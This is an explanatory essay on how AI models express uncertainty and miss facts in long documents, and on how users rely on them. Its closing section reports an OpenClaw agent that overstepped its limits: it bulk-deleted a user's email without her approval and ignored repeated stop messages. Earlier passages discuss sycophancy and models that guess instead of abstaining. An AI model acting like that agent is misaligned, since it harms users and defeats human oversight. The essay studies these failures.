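A model's overconfidence can lead a careful user to the wrong decision. Suppose an error would cost her $500, and a $60 check catches 90% of errors. If the model states 90% confidence and she believes it, she puts the chance of an error at 10%. She then expects the check to prevent $45 in losses on average, which is less than its price, so she skips it. If the real chance of an error is 30%, the check would prevent $135 in losses on average, more than twice its price.

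However, a model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help users tell which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can push its ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The model in the table, which was right on 133 of 200 questions, would have an ECE of zero if it put "66.5%" on every answer. Researchers therefore also report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

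### Internal probability, wording and the reader's estimate

"Confidence" can refer to three things. The first is the model's internal probability. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities that the model computes for the tokens A, B, C and D. The second is the wording of the reply, such as "I'm not sure" or "I am 80% certain". The third is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. Ordinary users never see the internal probability, so it helps them only if the wording reflects it and they interpret the wording roughly as intended.

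*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal probabilities that their answers were right with readers' estimates. In the first experiment, 122 US adults each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high-school physics, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. For the trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its internal probability.

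| | Model's internal probability | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

(The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.)

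Participants who read ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities did much better on the same questions, so they held useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but most of it didn't reach the participants. Those who thought they knew a subject well were not noticeably better at judging the answers than the rest.

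The evidence that readers overestimate models in general is weaker. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of the models' internal probabilities, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the full set of 5,000. A reader who expected 85% accuracy would therefore have seemed to overestimate the model in the experiment, despite being about right for the full set.

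### Changing the words

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, and varied the length of the explanation. For all three models, the 179 participants gave higher estimates with each step up in stated confidence.

Readers also thought an answer was more likely to be right when its explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence. The long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones any better than the shortest replies did (average AUC 0.54 versus 0.57).

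This experiment changed some of the content as well as the wording. The researchers told the models to explain why they were unsure, and the models sometimes made up poor reasons. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity, but in the "not sure" version it added that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A short "not sure" version ended by naming a different answer as correct. Some readers may have lost confidence because of the bad physics rather than the words "not sure".

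*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may well be chance, though the larger differences are hard to explain that way. The rate was also 68% after "I would answer it's", so a phrase that expresses no particular confidence can lead to about as much reliance as "fairly sure".

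If wording has this much influence, matching it to the model's internal probability should help. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by simulation, keeping only the responses from the second experiment whose wording happened to match the probability, such as "not sure" when it was low. Readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones (see the last column of the table).

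These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649 and the ECE was 0.203, still better than with ordinary explanations. However, the wording participants saw often didn't match the probability, and people who spent months using a system where it consistently did might learn to rely on the wording more.

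Matching the wording to the probability improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs a way to find a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

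### "I'm not sure, but" in medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment, run in September 2023, in which participants could look things up. The researchers gave 404 US crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople can't answer. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. The researchers had adapted the answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot.

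One group saw answers without hedges. A second group saw answers half of which began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a third group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The rest of the text was identical, so this experiment isolates the effect of wording much better than the one with the carts.

| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
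|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Gave the right answer | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the system, 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges reduced users' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. The effects of impersonal hedges were in the same direction but could be due to chance. The group without AI did best, as expected when the AI is wrong half the time.

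People who saw only answers without hedges accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers. In another group, some answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure". That group accepted 56% of the wrong answers without a hedge and 48% of those with one.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. One participant explained, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

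### Can a model hedge too much?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that a model that hedges on every reply gives users no useful signal, just like one that always sounds certain. In the medical experiment, hedges placed at random still raised accuracy, which seems to contradict them, but that result depends on how often the AI was wrong.

A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If hedges are added at random, these effects cancel out when 26% of the AI's answers are wrong. If only 5% are wrong, random hedging lowers accuracy by about 2.4 points. Impersonal hedges would break even only if the AI were wrong about 43% of the time.

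These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and are uncertain. They also treat all mistakes as equally bad, but acting on a wrong dose may do far more harm than doubting a right one. In that case, hedging becomes worthwhile at a lower error rate. For a model that is usually right, hedges are much more useful when they fall on the wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong and hedges on 20. If the hedges cover 8 of the 10 errors, a user who checks only the hedged answers will review most of the errors with a fifth of the work of checking every answer. If the model hedges at random, those 20 checks will cover about 2 errors.

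Constant hedging could also change what people take a hedge to mean. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought the hedge was there to avoid liability or because of a rule about medical advice. If every answer carried a hedge, those few would be more or less right, and readers would have good reason to skip the hedges.

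*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment on where in an answer to show uncertainty. Marking it on individual tokens made people agree with the AI more, without making them better at detecting errors. Marking it on relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less. Perhaps they assumed the unmarked parts had already been checked, which is also a risk with the traffic light that physicians saw in Pakistan. Marking the output as a whole made people less confident in their own final answers. So more detailed information about uncertainty is not necessarily safer.

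### Why training favours a guess

A model with no reliable information about a court case could say that it doesn't know, but models don't always do this. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a DeepSeek model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Birthdays don't follow a general pattern, so the model has to learn each one from the training text. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that after this stage the model's error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result also assumes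 the model is well calibrated at this stage, which the usual training objective encourages.

Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know" in these cases, but according to Kalai and colleagues, the way developers test models discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and guessing never lowers the score. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale might still rate such a reply below a passable answer that contains made-up information.

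Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 6 right. The guessing model scores 76 and the abstaining model 70, so a leaderboard ranks the guessing model higher even though it made 24 errors and the abstaining model made none.

Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model in each question how confident it has to be, and to set the penalty for an error to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect:

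*expected score* = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. The preprint gives it as 2, but that doesn't fit the formula. If the model is 60% confident, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. With this penalty, the guesser in the example above drops from 76 points to 4, while the honest model still scores 70.

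The threshold can reflect what is at stake. If a wrong drug dose is 19 times as bad as a right one is good, *t* should be 0.95. Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to match the penalty to the real harm in every application, and argue that even a somewhat arbitrary threshold works if the question states it. A model that adjusts to the stated threshold could then do well at any of them.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores are the main reason models guess. Developers can train a model with rewards that differ from public leaderboard scoring, and they have other reasons to want an answer every time, such as keeping users who would otherwise leave for a competitor. Kalai and colleagues did not compare a model trained with the penalty to one trained without it. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for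 accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

Training can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which the model states a confidence with its answer, and the reward combines correctness with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). In a simple version, the reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus that squared difference. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, the highest that any stated confidence can give.

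One worry about such a reward is that a model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. In the simple version of the reward, that response earns nothing, so the model scores higher if it gives its best answer and states its actual confidence.

Ryser and colleagues treated hallucination as inherent in these systems, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls it avoidable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are closer than they sound, since OpenAI agrees that no model will ever answer every question correctly. A model that abstained whenever it might be wrong would give users fewer wrong answers, but it would also leave unanswered many questions it would have got right.

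### Raters who prefer assured and agreeable answers

After the first stage of training, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research showing that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Hesitation is easier for raters to notice than an error, which may take an hour to find. The medical experiment fits this pattern, since first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system.

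In OpenAI's own tests, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so after it, which is consistent with such an effect. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Once the model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it, so the explanation may sound sure even if the internal probability of the answer was low. They did not test which cause is responsible, and both could be.

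Training on people's preferences can also increase sycophancy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe sycophantic models as adjusting their confidence to the user's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are right. A user may then mistake the model's agreement for independent support when it partly reflects her own opinion.

Suppose a woman is 60% sure that her rash is an allergy and asks a chatbot whether she is right. If the chatbot confirms 95% of correct guesses and only 10% of wrong ones, its agreement should raise her confidence to 93%. If it is sycophantic, and still confirms 95% of correct guesses but also 60% of wrong ones, her confidence should rise only to 70%. The two replies can be identical, so she has no way to know which figure applies. She would get better evidence by describing the rash without mentioning her theory.

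Many experiments on reliance would miss this harm. Some of the measures in the first section count over-reliance only when the user at first disagreed with the model. They leave out cases where the model confirms a user's wrong belief, even if she becomes certain enough to cancel a doctor's appointment.

Asking a model to check its own answer introduces a different bias. According to research cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models trained to follow instructions are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. This is another reason why asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real didn't help Schwartz. Asking again in a new session, without mentioning the user's opinion or the earlier answer, should avoid both biases, but it won't reveal an error that comes from the model's weights.

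### Developers' rules and missing measurements

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which describe how the two companies want their models to behave, both call for models to express uncertainty where it is warranted. Anthropic's constitution also covers reliance, and its test is whether the user would endorse that reliance on reflection.

That is a sensible test, but a model often lacks the facts to apply it. Writing all the code may suit a biologist who needs one chart and never wants to program again, but it would be bad for a trainee, as the quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggest. Both might send the same request, and the model has no basis for treating them differently unless the context window contains something about their aims.

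It is easier to measure whether models follow the rule on uncertainty, at least for questions with a definite answer. Developers already run their models on many such questions, and to calculate calibration they would only have to record a confidence for each answer alongside whether it was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked for calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They describe this as an illustration and not a complete survey, and companies may have unpublished figures. OpenAI did publish calibration results for GPT-4.

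Without these figures, outsiders can't tell from the reports whether 2026 models express uncertainty any better than the older models in the experiments. Higher accuracy doesn't show that they do, because a model that is right 95% of the time can still sound just as certain in the 5% of answers it gets wrong.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score. They regard this as compatible with a penalty for confident errors, and it would be easier to introduce because existing scores would stay the same. The calibration score should be based on the confidence the model expresses in writing, because well-calibrated internal probabilities would do little for users if the wording didn't reflect them. There is no agreed method yet for long, open-ended replies, and readers couldn't tell from a single percentage which sentence to doubt.

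Even a good score for a model's wording would not show how users respond to it. Outside experiments, people see hedges alongside citations and long explanations, and they may also remember earlier answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of real conversations show what users write next but mostly not what they believe or decide. A developer could count in its own logs how often its model writes "I'm not sure", but it would have to follow the users to learn whether anyone then checks the answer.

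## Facts missed in long documents

A model that lacks reliable information about a subject has to guess or decline to answer, so an obvious remedy is to give it the relevant document. Many models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for a long contract or several years of medical notes. If a user uploads a file that long and sees no error message, they can easily assume that the model has read all of it, as a careful colleague would.

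In one sense, a model has read the whole document, since it computes something from every token in the context window. But a sentence in the window can still have almost no influence on the answer. The people who asked chatbots about symptoms often left out the fact that mattered. With a long document, the answer can be wrong even when the user has supplied that fact.

### Position in the text

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Lost in the Middle*. They gave several models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Only one passage contained the answer, and the researchers varied its position.

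The models usually did best when the passage containing the answer was at the start or the end of the input. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when it got only that passage, and 56.1% when it got no passages and had to answer from its weights alone. When it got 20 or 30 passages with the answer in the middle, it could do worse than with none. A version of the model with a context window four times as large performed almost identically on inputs that fitted both.

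The pattern has changed since then. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models mostly favoured text nearest the end. With long inputs, they often did better when the fact was in the middle than when it was at the start. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a training method that uses synthetic questions about short segments of long texts, which greatly reduced the tendency to miss facts in the middle. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models with a sentence hidden at 11 positions and found that position made no notable difference. The old advice to put important material first or last is therefore unreliable for newer models.

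Chroma still found that accuracy fell as the input got longer. The company works on software that retrieves passages for AI applications, so it has an interest in this result, but it published its code so others can repeat the tests.

### How attention divides among tokens

Part of the explanation lies in attention, the calculation by which a model weighs the text in its window. For each new token, the model gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches what is needed. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

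*weight of a token* = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose one token contains the decisive fact and has a score of 5, while irrelevant tokens have a score of 0. Since e^5 is about 148 and e^0 is 1, the first token's weight depends on the rest of the window as follows.

| Other tokens in the window | Calculation | Weight of the decisive token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that score 0 | 148 ÷ (148 + 1,000) | 13% |
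| 10,000 that score 0 | 148 ÷ (148 + 10,000) | 1.5% |
| 1,000 that score 0 and nine rivals that score 5 | 148 ÷ (10 × 148 + 1,000) | 6% |

Each rival takes as much weight as 148 irrelevant tokens. The rivals might be earlier drafts of the same clause in a contract, or old doses of the same drug in a medical record.

Better training can compensate for irrelevant text by widening the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens. If the decisive token scored 7.3 instead of 5, its weight among 10,000 irrelevant tokens would go back to 13%. Higher scores help much less when several tokens match equally well. If all ten matching tokens scored 7.3, the right one would still get less than 10% of the weight, however short the rest of the text. The model needs a detail that distinguishes the right token from the other nine, such as a date.

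Real models have many layers of attention heads. The heads in a layer do this calculation in parallel, each with its own scores. A low weight in one head doesn't mean the model will miss the fact, and the example can't be used to predict an error rate. It also leaves out position, which real models take into account.

### Invented answers and missed answers

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, using 172 billion tokens. He generated the documents from a database of invented facts, so he knew every right answer in advance. Some questions could be answered from a single document, and others required combining several. He also included trap questions about things the documents did not contain.

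Twenty-six of the models took the test with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. All but one did worse with the longer text, and the median fall was 10.4 percentage points. (The exception was a very small model that got fewer than 30% of the questions right at either length.) Nineteen of the 26 also invented answers to trap questions more often. Roig tested 11 models with 200,000 tokens as well, including these four:

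| | Accuracy at 32K / 128K / 200K | Invented answers to trap questions at 32K / 128K / 200K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94% / 88% / 83% | 7% / 8% / 11% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91% / 80% / 72% | 12% / 17% / 28% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87% / 64% / 62% | 29% / 39% / 43% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93% / 86% / 38% | 7% / 14% / 72% |

GLM 4.6's score fell by about 7 points as the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, then by another 48 as it grew to 200,000. A firm that had tried the model only on moderately long files would have had no warning of the second drop.

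The 10.4-point fall is in overall accuracy, which includes questions that combine documents, so it does not measure how often models overlook a single fact. Questions that combine documents get harder as the input grows simply because there are more documents to combine. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% on these questions and from 93% to 82% on questions about one document.

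Trap questions ask about something the document doesn't contain, as a user might when asking for the termination fee in a contract that has none. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but invented answers to 53% of the trap questions. A user who tests such a model only on facts he knows are in the file will trust it far too much.

Roig tested open-weight models, many of which were no longer current in late 2026. The best closed models now do very well on at least one demanding search task. In OpenAI's MRCR test, the model has to find a particular request in a long conversation that contains several similar ones. With eight similar requests in a conversation of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and its successor Astra 96.3%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In conversations half as long, Astra scored 100%. Willison wrote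 that OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the field's ongoing challenges.

This is real progress on the harder part of the attention problem, because the test contains many competing passages. However, OpenAI ran it on its own models and reported each model's best score at any effort setting. The question also specifies exactly what to look for, while someone who uploads a lease may only ask whether it contains anything unusual. Chroma found that accuracy fell faster with length when the question and the relevant sentence were less similar. It cites a question from an earlier benchmark about which character has been to Helsinki. In the text, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, but Helsinki isn't mentioned, so the model also has to know that the museum is there.

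### Length or competing text

In the attention example, both irrelevant text and competing tokens reduce the weight of the decisive token. Researchers disagree about which reduces accuracy more in real models. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, had five small open models find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text. Filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence barely reduced accuracy. Four of the models stayed at 97% or above with up to about 4,000 tokens, and one that could take longer inputs stayed at 96% or above with 32,000.

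When the surrounding text consisted of other "secret code" sentences, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Across the five models, the share of attention that remained on the right sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, while length explained 2% to 8%.

However, these accuracy figures make the models look worse at reading than they are. Most of the loss in accuracy came from sentences that gave the river a different code, and nothing in the text indicated which code was right. With one such sentence, even a perfect reader would be right only half the time, and the 32,000-token texts contained about 50. In short texts where no sentence gave the river a second code, the models were right at least 97% of the time.

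Chroma's test of competing text is fairer because a careful reader could always find the answer. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one of the misleading sentences gave the best writing advice from a college professor. Even one such sentence lowered accuracy, and the effect grew as the input got longer. Claude models often responded that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

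The main evidence that input length itself lowers accuracy comes from a 2025 experiment by Du and colleagues, which Yinuo Liu describes and partly repeats. Du and colleagues hid the filler text from the model's attention but left its positions empty, so the relevant text was as far away as before. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens.

Yinuo Liu found similar losses with this method on exam questions. In the secret-code task, however, hiding the filler lowered the score by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower it. Training never includes such long gaps, so the gaps themselves may lower scores. But about 4,000 tokens of visible blank space also lowered one small model's exam score, from 59.1% to 36.0%, compared with 57.5% for neutral text. Length may therefore still hurt reasoning even if it hardly affects the search for a known sentence.

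One of Chroma's results doesn't fit either explanation neatly. All 18 models did better when the sentences surrounding the relevant one were shuffled than when they formed coherent essays, even though the sentences and total length were the same. Chroma offers no firm explanation.

In ordinary documents, length and competition grow together, since a 300-page contract has more clauses about liability than a 10-page one. The dispute over which of them causes missed facts matters mostly for choosing a remedy. If competition is the main cause, removing superseded drafts helps more than cutting harmless boilerplate, and Yinuo Liu recommends removing the drafts. That advice rests mainly on one artificial task and models far smaller than the ones most people use. It is also hard to follow in a medical record, because somebody has to work out which of two conflicting entries is current before deleting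 the other.

### Long searches and long conversations

An agent's context window fills up as it searches the web. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models with windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As searches got longer, the models more often gave up or gave a wrong answer with low confidence, long before the window was full. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, GLM-4.7 ended 58.2% of its attempts in one of these two ways.

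Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, since many of the failures were on questions the same model usually got right. The models failed this way more often when the window contained more unsuccessful attempts. Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching only reduced the figure from 58.2% to 57.8%.

An agent that reports finding nothing does little harm to someone relying on it. An uncertain answer is riskier, because the doubt may appear only in the model's reasoning. In one example, the agent noted in its reasoning that it could not fully verify a detail, but its answer was only a number, which was wrong. A user who saw only the number would have had no reason to check it. The doubt is still useful if software acts on it. Xia and colleagues ran each search eight times and ignored the attempts in which the agent was unsure or gave up, which raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points on average.

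Replacing the search history with a summary whenever it reached 32,000 tokens raised GLM-4.7's accuracy on BrowseComp from 33.8% to 49.0%. But the average number of tool calls rose from 28 to 63, and 41.6% of attempts ended without an answer.

Conversations with people grow in the same way. Chroma asked models 306 questions about chat histories that averaged 113,000 tokens, then repeated the questions with extracts of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did much better with the extracts. One question asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. This answer is safer than an invented number, but it is still false. If a doctor asks whether a record mentions a penicillin allergy, a false "no" could lead her to prescribe penicillin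 to a patient who is allergic to it.

A model can also undo earlier work as a conversation continues. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *FRONTALK*, had 20 models build websites over ten rounds of instructions from a simulated user. They measured how much of the earlier work survived:

*forgetting rate* = 1 − (earlier features that work at the end ÷ earlier features that worked when first built)

According to the abstract, this rate is 8.0% to 28.2%. If 50 features worked when the model built them, a rate of 28% means that 14 no longer work at the end. New code can break old code even when the model takes both requests into account, so a broken feature doesn't necessarily mean that the model missed an instruction. A user who checks only the latest change won't notice the broken features. Wu and colleagues brought the rate close to zero with an agent that tested the website after each round,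 compared it with all the instructions so far, and had the model correct the faults.

### One line in a medical record

Suppose a woman claims compensation for a back injury after a car accident. Her 400-page medical record includes a physiotherapist's note from three years before the accident that mentions the same pain. An insurance reviewer uploads the record to an AI assistant and asks for a history of her back problems. The reply describes the accident, the scan and the operation but omits the note. Every sentence in the reply is true, but the omission could lead to the wrong decision on the claim.

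Wisedocs, a company that processes medical records, has built a test of how well language models answer questions about such records. Its *Benchmarking LLMs For Medical Document Work* describes ten cases, with questions that range from simple look-ups to ones that combine facts from across the record. The company padded the records with text from unrelated medical and insurance forms. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, now runs the test independently. The most accurate model in its results is GPT-6.2 Sol, at 98.9%.

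However, a reply like the one about the back injury could pass an accuracy test, because it contradicts nothing in the record. Artificial Analysis therefore checks completeness separately, and its main score counts only responses that are complete and contradict nothing. The 98.9% doesn't measure how many replies a reviewer could safely base a decision on.

Finding an omission is also expensive. Reading 400 pages at a page a minute takes almost seven hours, which costs about $400 at $60 an hour. If 1% of such replies leave out a decisive line, and a full reading catches 90% of these omissions, then by the checking rule the reading is worth its cost only when an omission costs more than about $44,000. A reviewer can reasonably skip the full reading for a small claim and accept that the model will occasionally miss something. The loss can be far greater when a patient is about to receive a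 drug, so somebody should at least check the allergies and current medicines in the record itself.

### Retrieving, splitting and quoting

Software can search the file for passages related to the question and put only those into the model's window. Chroma's results with 300-token extracts indicate how much this could help, but the extracts came from a dataset that already marked the relevant parts. Ordinary retrieval can miss the decisive line, and then the model can't use it. Fetching more passages to be safe brings back the problem of long inputs. In experiments by Nelson Liu and colleagues, going from 20 retrieved passages to 50 raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5 points.

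*Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Medical Question Answering* (2025) found that retrieval excelled in some difficult cases but was still limited where the order of events mattered. For example, an old note might state "no known allergies" while a later one describes hives after a dose of amoxicillin. A search for "allergies" matches the old note better, so the software may retrieve that note and leave out the later one.

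Another option is to split the record into 20 parts, ask the same question about each and combine the replies. Each part contains less irrelevant text and fewer passages that could be mistaken for the answer. But facts that matter only in combination, such as a drug dose and a poor kidney test result, can end up in different parts. Splitting also gives the model more chances to invent an answer. If none of the 20 parts contains the answer and the model invents one for 1% of such parts, about 18% of searches will produce at least one invented answer.

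Xia and colleagues tested a related method, in which the main agent gave parts of a search to sub-agents that returned only summaries. Average accuracy over three benchmarks rose from 54.4% to 64.9% for Qwen3.5, the best result of any method they tried with that model. For GLM-4.7 it rose from 51.8% to 57.5%, a smaller gain than with any of the simpler methods. The benefit of splitting a task therefore depends on how well the model can divide it.

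A user can also ask the model to quote the sentences that support its answer, then search the file for them. This exposes nearly every invented passage within seconds, but it does almost nothing to reveal omissions. For example, a model may correctly quote clause 4 of a contract, which caps the supplier's liability, but miss clause 31, which lifts the cap for data breaches. The quotation can even make matters worse. In Chanda's study, dermatology physicians were less likely to resist wrong advice when they thought a source supported it.

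A firm that handles many similar documents can measure the risk by testing the model on files its staff have already read closely. It can ask about the lines that turned out to be decisive and include some questions about clauses that don't exist. The test files should be as long as the longest ones the firm intends to use, since GLM 4.6 still seemed sound at 128,000 tokens.

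## An agent that deleted email after losing an instruction

In a long session, software can remove a line from a model's context window to make room for new text, whereas a line the model overlooks in a long document is still there. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, believes her instruction was removed this way in February 2026, when an AI agent began deleting email from her inbox although she had told it to wait for her approval.

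### Deletions that chat messages did not stop

The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model use a person's accounts and command line. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and could message it from her phone. It had worked well for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. She then asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to."

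Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of the session, in which the agent runs one command after another to trash email in bulk. A comment on one command describes it as a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that is not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

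The screenshot documents the commands and the ignored messages, but the explanation of the cause comes from Yue. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. The keep list fits this account, since it suggests that the agent still had some results of its earlier work. But Yue also said that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files beforehand and might have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Nobody has published the session logs or an analysis by OpenClaw's developers, according to CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*.

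The agent's later account doesn't establish whether the instruction was still in its context window when it deleted the emails. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered that she had told it not to act without her approval. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question repeated the instruction, so the model could have agreed whether or not the instruction was in the window during the deletions. The figure of "hundreds" of emails in press reports also comes from this reply.

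Compaction is a poor explanation for why the agent ignored Yue's stop messages. Yue sent them during the deletions, and compaction normally leaves the most recent messages intact.

### What success on a small inbox could show

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Those weeks did provide some evidence about how the agent handled small inboxes. Thirty clean runs, for example, would be fair evidence of a low failure rate on them, because an agent that made unapproved deletions in 10% of such runs would get through 30 without any only about 4% of the time.

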